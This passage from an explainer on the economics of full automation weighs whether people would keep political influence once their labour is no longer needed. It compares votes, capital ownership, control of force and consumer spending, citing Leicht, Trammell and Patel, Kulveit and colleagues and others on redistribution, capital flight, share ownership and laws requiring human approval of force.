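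People would keep their political influence at first because habits and laws change slowly. Leicht concedes to the optimists that redistribution has grown for centuries and kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technological, which should have weakened ordinary people's influence over the state.

Support for welfare would decay because owners and recipients would no longer share the experience of working. Most voters now work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help, so welfare still feels partly like insurance. Owners who had never worked alongside the people they supported might come to see them as freeloaders. The payments could stop even if they cost little. Leicht points out that the United States cut its foreign aid although the sums were small and the reported benefits large. By the time recipients noticed the decline in support, they would have no leverage to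 reverse it.

The foreign aid example is weaker than it looks, because the people who lost the aid could not vote in American elections. It shows what can happen to people who have neither work nor votes to offer, but citizens of an automated democracy would still have votes, at least at first.

### What else gives people influence?

| Source of influence | Does it depend on being needed for work? | What else does it need? |
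|---|---|---|
| Votes | Not directly | Officials and armed forces that accept the result |
| Ownership of capital | No, once people own it | Courts that protect property |
| Control of law and force | Partly, while governments need human police, soldiers and officials | Command over any machines that replace them |
| Consumer spending | Mostly, because most people spend wages | Another source of income |

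Voters might achieve more after automation than before it. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that redistribution should become easier for as long as democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, and that reason would disappear. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay.

Taxing capital is difficult because its owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much in the second country as in the first. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might when robots build robots, it takes a year. Voters in one country could therefore lose their tax base quickly unless other governments cooperated.

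Income from owning capital could replace wages altogether. In the worked example at the start, sixty workers shared 90 units in wages while the owners of capital received 910. If the workers owned a tenth of the capital, they would receive 91 units from it, about as much as their wages.

Most people own far less than that. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which would gain little value from automation.

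The most valuable AI companies may be even harder to buy into. Private firms held 19% of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. They think the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 after full automation. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Ownership also gives people influence only while others respect their property rights. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that the forecast implicitly assumes these rights will last indefinitely, however large the fortunes, and that people will still own most of the capital and control what happens to it.

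Governments today are restrained by their reliance on human recruits to enforce the law and use force. A government can't safely mistreat the families of its own soldiers, and the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints. Trammell and Patel reply that "real power" can also come from the ability to destroy, which people need not lose when they lose their jobs. They compare this to fitness, which people once got from physical work and now get from the gym. They hope a society could spread enough of this power to give everyone a say without letting anyone cause a catastrophe, but they don't explain how.

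**Consumer spending** is the weakest of the four. Leicht argues that companies' need for customers would not force owners to keep everyone supplied with money, because a small group of owners could do the buying instead. If a government taxes owners 100 units and gives the money to the public to spend, it adds little demand beyond what the owners could have created by spending the 100 units themselves.

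Votes and ownership depend on someone enforcing them. A court order against a powerful company achieves nothing if the police ignore it, and the same is true of an election result if the army rejects it. Who commands automated police and armies may therefore matter more than how many shares people own.

### Should people secure lasting claims while they are still needed?

If workers' leverage is temporary, they have reason to exchange it for something permanent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the poor did this when they used an occasional threat to win the vote. Workers today could press for a stake in the companies that automate their jobs, or a legal right to a share of AI profits. Leicht's account of slow decay suggests they would need to act early, because people who waited until their institutions failed would have little left to bargain with.

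In the worked example, a 10% pay rise would cost the owners 9 units a year, about as much as giving the workers 1% of the capital. If machines took all the jobs after ten years, the pay rise would have brought the workers 90 units in total. The 1% stake would have brought them 91 by then and would keep paying afterwards.

Owners can make the same calculation, so they would probably fight harder against the stake. Workers may not want the stake either. SK hynix's production workers rejected a deal that paid most of their bonus in shares and settled for one with more cash. A worker with rent to pay may reasonably value money this year more than protection against something that might never happen.

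People can also lose a stake after they have won it. Some would sell their shares, and others would fall behind those who reinvest more. If two families start with the same amount of capital and it earns 20% a year, the one that reinvests everything will have nearly six times as much after 20 years as the one that spends half its returns. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to force the rich to spend more and stop the poor from spending their last assets.

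A government could cancel people's ownership claims. Leicht raises this problem for proposals to give everyone some compute, because it would be easy to take from people who had no other leverage. Ordinary company shares might be safer than a special scheme for the public, because cancelling them would also alarm rich shareholders, though a government could still tax or dilute small holdings.

Drago and Laine doubt that any purely institutional solution would be stable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to put it in the hands of ordinary users, so that governments and companies still need people. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human work essential forever is hopeless. Restrepo's model supports their view: machines eventually do at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on. Keeping people useful for longer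 could still give them more time to secure other claims.

There is also a case for waiting to redistribute. A richer society could afford more generous redistribution, and taxing capital now might slow the growth that would pay for it. Leicht doubts that full automation is coming. But waiting is safe only if voters still control the government when they act, so Leicht wants governments to prepare new institutions now and to slow automation where those institutions could not keep up.

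The most urgent protections for people's political influence may be the ones that cost owners the least. For example, a law requiring human soldiers and police to approve any use of force against citizens would preserve their ability to refuse an order, and legislators could pass it without redistributing wealth. It would be easiest to pass while governments still need those soldiers and police. But Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in military roles to fall behind rivals that don't, so governments would face pressure from the start to abandon the law.
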